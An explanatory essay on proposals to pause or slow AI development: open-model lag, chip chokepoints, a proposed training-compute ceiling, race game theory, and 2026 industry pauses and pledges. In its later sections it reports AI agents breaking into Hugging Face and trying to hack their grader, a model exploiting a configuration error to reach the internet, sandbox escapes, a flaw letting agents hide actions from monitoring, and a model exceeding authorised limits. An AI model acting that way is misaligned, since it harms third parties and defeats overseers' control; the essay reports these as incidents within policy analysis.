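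Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't practise on, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity in October 2026 at six to seven months. Companies also delay releasing finished models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release and assumes a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Fable. With that delay, a four-month lag between releases means a gap of nearly eight months between finished models if the follower releases its model as soon as it is finished.

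But open models may be catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch up halved with each new era. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Two halvings are a weak basis for predicting a third. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Fable for their daily work, although an open model beats it on their tests.

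### When there is nobody left to copy

A halt by the leaders would probably delay AI by more than the four months or so that the followers would need to catch up. Some of the followers' speed comes from the leaders, so they would be unlikely to continue at the leaders' old pace. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho explains how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up.

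AI capabilities can spread when one developer reproduces a method that another has shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, which means training a model on text written by a stronger one. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to a smaller model. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude.

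Distillation takes skill, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that researchers have often seen a model get worse after training on a stronger model's output. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Neither method can take a follower past the leader, because it would then have nobody to copy.

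Suppose the followers are $L$ months behind when the leaders stop. They continue at the usual pace until they match the leaders' last model, and from then on they progress at a fraction $v$ of that pace. Whatever the leaders would have achieved $x$ months after the halt then arrives late by

$$L + x\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right)$$

months. Take a lag of four months and an advance that the leaders would have made in a year. If the followers keep up the old pace, the advance comes four months late. If they progress at half the pace, it comes 16 months late, and at a third of the pace, 28 months.

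Nobody knows what $v$ would be. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Mint in November 2026, thinks fast followers may well discover techniques that put them in front. Ho considers this less likely, because the companies with the most compute produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models. They can run more experiments, and some new methods only show their full value in very large models. But after a halt, the leaders' researchers, customers and investors might move to the followers. If the leaders' chips went too, $v$ could be close to 1. A government can't easily stop researchers from changing jobs, but it has a better chance of controlling where the chips go.

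### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. To print their fine circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Barnett doesn't expect a simpler way of making chips to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

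A few companies also own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

AI computing power is less concentrated by building than by owner. Epoch AI's counts don't fully support Barnett's claim that relatively few large data centres contain the vast majority of it. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributes about 15% of the world's AI computing power to 13 large American sites. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that by March 2026 the sites in Epoch AI's database had the computing power of 5.2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, out of a total of 20.2 million, or 26%. Epoch AI has looked hardest for the very largest sites, so most of the remaining chips are probably in smaller ones. Governments could find many of these from sales and electricity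 records, but they would have to visit far more than a few dozen buildings.

The largest sites matter most for training a leading model. In late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus, then the biggest, had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If an H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the run needs

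$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{8}$$

chip-hours. That would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly five months and, at \$2 an hour for each chip, cost about \$700 million. Developers spend even more on the experiments that come before such a run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026.

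Very few organisations can afford to build a leading AI model, whereas Kurzweil had many small projects in mind. But once someone has built one, matching its performance gets cheaper every year.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States has used the chip chokepoint against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip that earlier rules had blocked.

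The controls have helped keep Chinese developers short of compute. Ho calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. He doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China is behind in making its own chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the American lead may be growing.

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from following American ones closely. The Chinese companies have smuggled some chips, rented others through foreign cloud services, and learned from American models. In November 2026 Rajan judged that they were still only a few months behind and would not fall much further back unless the United States found a more effective way to deny them chips. Nobody knows how they would have done with free access to Nvidia's products, so the controls may have prevented China from taking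 the lead.

Like Britain's old ban on exporting textile machinery, these controls protect one country's lead without restraining anyone at home. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would remove the chokepoint if it succeeded. An agreement that bound both countries would weaken that reason but not remove it.

A shortage of compute could slow developers everywhere without singling out a country. Rajan reports that many American politicians want to pause approvals for new data centres, partly because of local complaints. He favours a pause because he expects scarce compute to force investors to use less of it for developing models. But AI companies could also raise prices or build abroad. A pause would limit the total amount of compute, and its owners would still decide how to use it.

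### A ceiling on training

The most detailed plan for controlling the use of compute comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed Singularity Institute where Yudkowsky worked in 2002, and Barnett is one of them. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think developers are not on track to make it safe. Their agreement would work as follows:

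1. The United States and China form a coalition and persuade as many other countries as possible to join.
2. Members ban any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. Governments locate the AI chips that already exist. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility.
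4. Officials track new chips from the factory, so that they don't disappear on the way to such a facility.
5. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which is allowed, or training new ones.
6. Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
7. The coalition denies chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. Against a country that tries to build superintelligence, it begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project.

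Scher and colleagues propose a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, which other developers have already copied and improved on, used about four times the limit.

At the speed per chip used above for Grok 4, the limit of 16 H100s would mean taking about five years to perform $10^{24}$ operations. To reach that ceiling in a month, a company would need nearly a thousand, which would be much harder to hide in an office.

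Distinguishing training from ordinary use is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access at first and to rely later on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. According to Barnett, these mechanisms are still only prototypes and demonstrations, and they would have to withstand attacks by governments. If nobody trusted the mechanisms, states might have to switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it. Switching off the chips would also prevent states from using existing models.

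The ceiling on training compute would not last without the ban on research. A model's abilities depend on how much compute goes into training and on how well the algorithms use it. If researchers kept improving the algorithms, a training run below the ceiling could eventually produce the kind of model the ceiling was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and exempting AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

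The paper suggests that anything smaller is unlikely to last long. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that an agreement between only the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The six-month estimate may be too low, because it assumes that a Chinese company would keep advancing without American models to learn from.

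### From 100,000 chips to fewer than one

How long a ceiling could last depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Barnett reports estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Starting with a run that needs 100,000 chips, and keeping its length the same, the number of chips needed after $t$ years is

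$$\frac{100{,}000}{r^{t}},$$

where $r$ is the yearly reduction.

| Yearly reduction | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,333 | 11,111 | 3,704 | 8 years |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 1,667 | 28 | less than 1 | 2.1 years |

After three years at the slow rate, inspectors would still be looking for a large computer room, but at the fast rate the plan would already have failed because one chip would be enough.

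The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who examined how accurately language models predict text. Exam scores can give very different estimates. In his 2026 essay, Ho looks at Alibaba models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The savings in compute were severalfold on a set of difficult science questions but several powers of ten on a set of mathematics problems, a result that, taken alone, would suggest compute hardly matters any more.

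The size of the model also affects the estimate. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves more compute in a large model than in a small one. The choice of years matters too, because the Transformer was a sudden improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at a threefold annual rate. An average over a period that includes such a jump will be much higher than one over the years of slower progress after it.

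Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on whose compute is counted. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output seems to need remarkably little compute, but this leaves out the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Counting part of that compute toward the copy removes some of the apparent progress in algorithms. This matters for a ceiling, because followers could keep copying existing models but would have no stronger ones to copy.

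The fastest rates would therefore probably not continue under the agreement. Testing a new algorithm at scale takes a lot of compute, and a ceiling would rule out the largest tests even if research were legal. But nobody knows how much progress would slow. Scher and colleagues also warn that an approach quite unlike today's might need far less compute, and that a record of steady improvement would not help predict such a drop.

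### How governments could lose the option

In "The Closing Window", Barnett asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today could still do so later. He describes threats to that option, including better algorithms and the spread of chips to so many owners and countries that nobody could account for enough of them. Governments might add to this spread by secretly stockpiling chips in case of a future ban. Barnett thinks such a wide spread might be impossible to reverse in practice.

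Control would be harder still if a company had already trained a dangerous model. Inspectors could no longer concentrate on training, because running the model would also be dangerous and would take only a few chips. Deleting it would not reassure a rival government, since the developer has no reliable way to prove that no copy remains. If the model could do AI research itself, a ban on human researchers would achieve much less. Barnett concludes that a restriction has to come before such a model exists, although nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment.

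Open-weight models already illustrate part of this problem. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the leading models' performance within a year. In October 2026 its researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had used published fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. GLM-5.3 is far from catastrophic, but a ceiling on new training would not affect it, because people already have copies.

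Barnett also expects restrictions to become politically harder as people and businesses come to rely on AI and as the companies that sell it gain influence. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement nearly impossible.

Barnett's recommendations would cost much less than a halt. Governments would record where large stocks of chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent compute instead of buying it. They would also keep the chip supply chain concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and require developers to report their models' dangerous abilities. He argues that a government would need nearly the same equipment and inspectors to slow or steer AI as to stop it, so a government that only wants to guide AI also has a reason to invest in them.

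### Surveillance and lost benefits

Kurzweil warned that giving up a broad field would require a totalitarian state. Scher and colleagues propose a much narrower agreement, but it would still have officials keep track of certain scientists and question them about their work. They admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course threatens freedom more, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of it. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what scientists publish about nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and keeping the process open.

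That comparison works only for someone who expects superintelligence. Anyone who doubts it is coming will see a real loss of privacy in exchange for protection against an imaginary dictator. How much privacy people lose also depends on when the agreement starts. While dangerous training needs thousands of chips, inspectors could leave home computers alone. If algorithms improved until a home computer was enough, inspectors would have to watch everyone, and Kurzweil would be right. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching everyone would be possible and say it would not be morally desirable, which is one reason they want to restrict research early.

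Some people may find the plan too lenient because it doesn't destroy the chips. A government that abandoned the agreement could quickly start a forbidden training run. If everyone had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the extra risk so that people can keep using today's AI. They are optimistic that good monitoring and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a violator.

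They also accept that a halt would give up valuable inventions, perhaps for decades. The ceiling would prevent a new general model from using as much compute as several that people can already download, although small, specialised models for medicine could continue. They consider this worth it because, they write, many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. In the 2023 survey they cite, however, only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines came to outperform people at every task.

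Whether a halt to AI development would save lives overall can depend on the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If unrestricted AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would result in about 120 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A halt that removed a 10% chance of AI killing all 8 billion people alive would save 800 million lives on average, but if the chance was only 1%, it would save 80 million and do more harm than good. This calculation assumes that the halt works, and it ignores future generations, for whom extinction would be far worse than a delay.

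## Will competing AI developers and states slow down?

Two companies can both want AI to arrive more slowly and still have good reason to hurry, as an invented game shows. Each company is trying to build a very powerful AI and can either go slowly or race. The winner gets 100, and the loser gets 40 because it shares some of the benefits. If the AI causes a disaster, both get nothing. A company that races always beats one that goes slowly. Two companies at the same speed each win half the time, so each gets 70 on average if there is no disaster.

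Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if both companies go slowly, 30% if one races and 50% if both race. If both go slowly, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 70 = 63. If only one races, it can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 and its slow rival 0.7 × 40 = 28. If both race, each can expect 0.5 × 70 = 35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing has a higher expected payoff whatever the rival does (70 against 63, or 35 against 28), yet if both race, each can expect only 35 instead of 63.

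Different risks produce a different game:

| Risk if both slow / one races / both race | If the rival goes slowly | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% / 50% | Slow 63, race 70 | Slow 28, race 35 | Always race |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | Slow 63, race 60 | Slow 24, race 35 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% / 40% / 70% | Slow 63, race 60 | Slow 24, race 21 | Always go slowly |

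When a single racing company raises the risk to 40%, two slow companies have no reason to change. But a company that expects its rival to race should still race. If $q$ is the chance that the rival goes slowly, going slowly is better when

$$63q + 24(1-q) > 60q + 35(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{11}{14} \approx 79\%.$$

Inspections would help most in this case, because a company that could see its rival going slowly would also go slowly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that saw this would know it could win by racing, so an agreement would also need penalties. If two racing companies face a 70% risk, neither needs an agreement to slow down.

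In her 2022 essay, Grace objects to calling AI an arms race without checking whether people face the incentives of one. A country that builds more weapons than its rival usually ends up stronger. But if an AI would probably kill everyone, including its makers, they would gain little by finishing first. Grace also thinks that convincing other people of the danger is easier than many assume. If she is right, a company or government can change its rivals' incentives by changing what they believe.

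### A small lead and a large risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The number $e$ measures enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

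Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader takes care $s$, the second team can accept defeat and expect $(1-e)s$. Or it can reduce its own care to just below $s-\Delta$, win, and expect about $s-\Delta$. Winning is the better choice if

$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader's level of care is therefore limited to $\Delta/e$ (its lead divided by the level of enmity), with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's level of care is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, the risk falls to 60% if enmity is 0.5 and to zero if enmity is 0.2.

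Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to reduce the leader's advantage. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With complete enmity, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This counts against plans that rely on openness between companies. But the model doesn't include agreements, so it offers little evidence about the value of learning that a rival is keeping one.

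Sharing the prize can slow a race even if nobody becomes less hostile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. If a similar promise in the invented game made the winner hand 15 of its 100 to the loser, racing past a slow rival would be worth 59.5 instead of 70, and going slowly against a racing rival would be worth 38.5 instead of 28. Both companies would then do better by going slowly, even with the risks that produced the prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty is making the winner pay after it has gained an enormous advantage.

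In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Volunteers in a simple game risk far less than a company does, but the result suggests that even if the leading company promises to be careful, the company in second place may not be.

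### A rival who sees less danger

The case for slowing together weakens if the rivals disagree about the risk. Suppose one company believes the risks in the last row of the table and its rival believes those in the first. The rival will race whatever the other does. The cautious company will still go slowly, because by its own estimates 24 is better than 21, but it will believe that its rival is taking a 40% risk with everyone's future. If the cautious company instead believes the risks in the middle row, it will race because its rival is racing, even though it would prefer that both go slowly.

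AI developers often disagree about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could afford to train a leading model in 2026, so the beliefs of a handful of executives and governments matter much more than those of other developers.

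### How a year's pause can delay AI by five months

A pause may also delay AI development by less than its full length, because companies can keep buying chips while it lasts. When it ends, they can use the added compute to catch up on some of the research they missed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) offers a way to estimate this effect. His model runs from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, but four times as much compute only doubles the pace of research, so the pace doubles every year. The total research done by month $T$ is then proportional to $2^{T/12}-1$, and the companies need $2^{18/12}-1 \approx 1.83$ units of research to finish.

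If they stop for the first twelve months and then resume at full speed, they finish when

$$2^{T/12} - 2^{12/12} = 1.83, \quad\text{or}\quad T \approx 23.2\ \text{months}.$$

The year-long pause has delayed the result by about five months. The same pause starting in month 15 would delay it by ten to eleven months, because less research would be left to speed up with the extra chips. A rule that also limited chip purchases would make the pause more effective. Investors might impose such a limit themselves if they didn't want to pay for idle chips. Safety researchers could also use the full twelve months, since Gan's pause stops only the work that makes models more capable.

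Gan also compares three competing companies with three that follow a common rule. Each competitor gets the full advantage of moving faster but counts only its own share of the extra risk. The competitors take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for them jointly extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%. By Gan's formula, this means reducing capability research from half of each company's compute to about 0.06%, so in practice his slow path would begin with a near halt.

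If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, still leaves a 53.6% risk. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Publishing every discovery immediately would also remove the race, because nobody could get ahead. But Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that their foreign rivals can read what they publish.

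These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The model therefore can't show how dangerous AI is or prove that companies will race. It is more useful for comparing restraint by one company with restraint by all of them.

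### Letters and pledges

Thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed the March 2023 open letter that Kurzweil declined to sign. No leading laboratory is known to have paused in response, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He considers current models far more informative. This supports pausing late, when researchers have something relevant to study, but a late pause leaves less room for error in judging how close the danger is.

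In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The letter had asked for a six-month pause, but the proposed ban might never end. The ban was also narrower, since it did not cover ordinary AI.

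Anthropic meanwhile became less willing to stop alone. In February 2026 it dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is unsurprising if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that paused while its rivals were close would lose its position and perhaps reduce the total risk very little. But the change removed a promise that might have encouraged others to stop.

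In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This request fits the middle row of the table, where companies would go slowly if they could trust one another.

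The AI Futures Project has made a much more ambitious proposal, to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's worked example, which Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and a government sets a limit on it. The group judges that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, which is still very high.

### What OpenAI paused

The first notable pauses of 2026 followed an accident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. A large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

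Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because, without a formal agreement, any of the companies could have overtaken the others.

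On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, including Brotli, a common data compression tool. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these flaws allowed agents to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted internet access further, and resumed training on 1 October.

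That pause, now over, had a practical use, but it is less clear whether eleven days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

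OpenAI also accepted a real cost by refusing to sell one version of a model, but it continued developing the series. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, according to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter on AI.

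### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He argued for slowing down because AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training altogether.

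His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei therefore wanted the government to consider waivers. It also quotes Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", because less careful people would take their place if they stopped.

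Other executives responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on the same day. *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noting that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected new guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

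Altman matched Amodei's promise about evaluators, which requires a company to give up some privacy but not to fall behind its competitors. Even that promise has been hard to keep. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, accepting four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan argues that audits could make each company's work safer, but the accord would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. This seems right unless an audit takes so long that it delays a model.

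A shared limit on the speed of AI development requires a way to measure that speed. In November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity can't fall below 1 on the textbook definition, so these figures must use another scale.

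This would be much more precise than the 2023 letter's "more powerful than GPT-4". But Pachocki named no threshold, and no company has bound itself to one. He also concedes that new reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so companies could respect the limit and still keep racing.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic then postponed the start of its next model's training, as Amodei (2026) disclosed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that pretraining, the long first stage, would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and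 that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure he has a point, but smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says they would make up for part of the delay. It also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If these transfers are permanent, they might slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does.

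Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of "more than a month" on 26 October in a document for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, since funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

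Anthropic has also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future ones more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every four months, the voluntary rule would keep each model out of that research for about an eighth of the time before its successor arrived, while the proposed law would keep it out for between half and three quarters of that time. Both rules exempt safety research or would need to, so somebody would have to decide whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable.

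A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Two rival companies were now publicly proposing limits on themselves, which would have been hard to imagine in 2023, though the limits differed and neither set was law.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

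Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are enormous, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Only the first of the three reasons depends on whether others stop, and it would be much weaker if China paused too. Thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Thezvi also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

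Whether Amodei would welcome a universal pause affects what governments should negotiate. If he would, his objection is mainly about enforcement, and better inspections could change his mind. If he would still oppose it, the disagreement is about how to weigh lost cures against the risk of disaster. Amodei feels that loss personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But a six-week delay also postpones benefits, so he evidently accepts some of that loss in exchange for safety.

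### Has the whole field slowed?

By early December 2026, companies had paused parts of their work, but there was no good evidence that the field as a whole had slowed. OpenAI had resumed training a month before Anthropic's delay began. Companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and the leading companies' flagships followed in November.

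Model releases are a poor measure of a recent slowdown because companies trained those models earlier. Anthropic's delay, for example, will affect models that come out in 2027. METR provides a better indication. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, they estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

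At that speed, a six-week delay has a modest effect. Even if Anthropic made no progress during the delay, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, so the company would still be moving much faster than before. METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and progress elsewhere may be slower. But it suggests that slowing the field would require restrictions that grow with the speed of research, since a fixed delay will matter less and less.

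### Washington and Beijing

A law that bound every American company would still not bind Chinese companies. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House said the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither government reason to believe the other is developing AI slowly.

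Trump and Xi met again in China in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this after the talks, but no written statement from them includes it. Even if both armies followed this unwritten rule about using AI in war, it would not slow AI development. Trump also said that the United States opposed anything to "control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". If he means that, he thinks racing to develop it is safe. Some members of Congress see the race very differently. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

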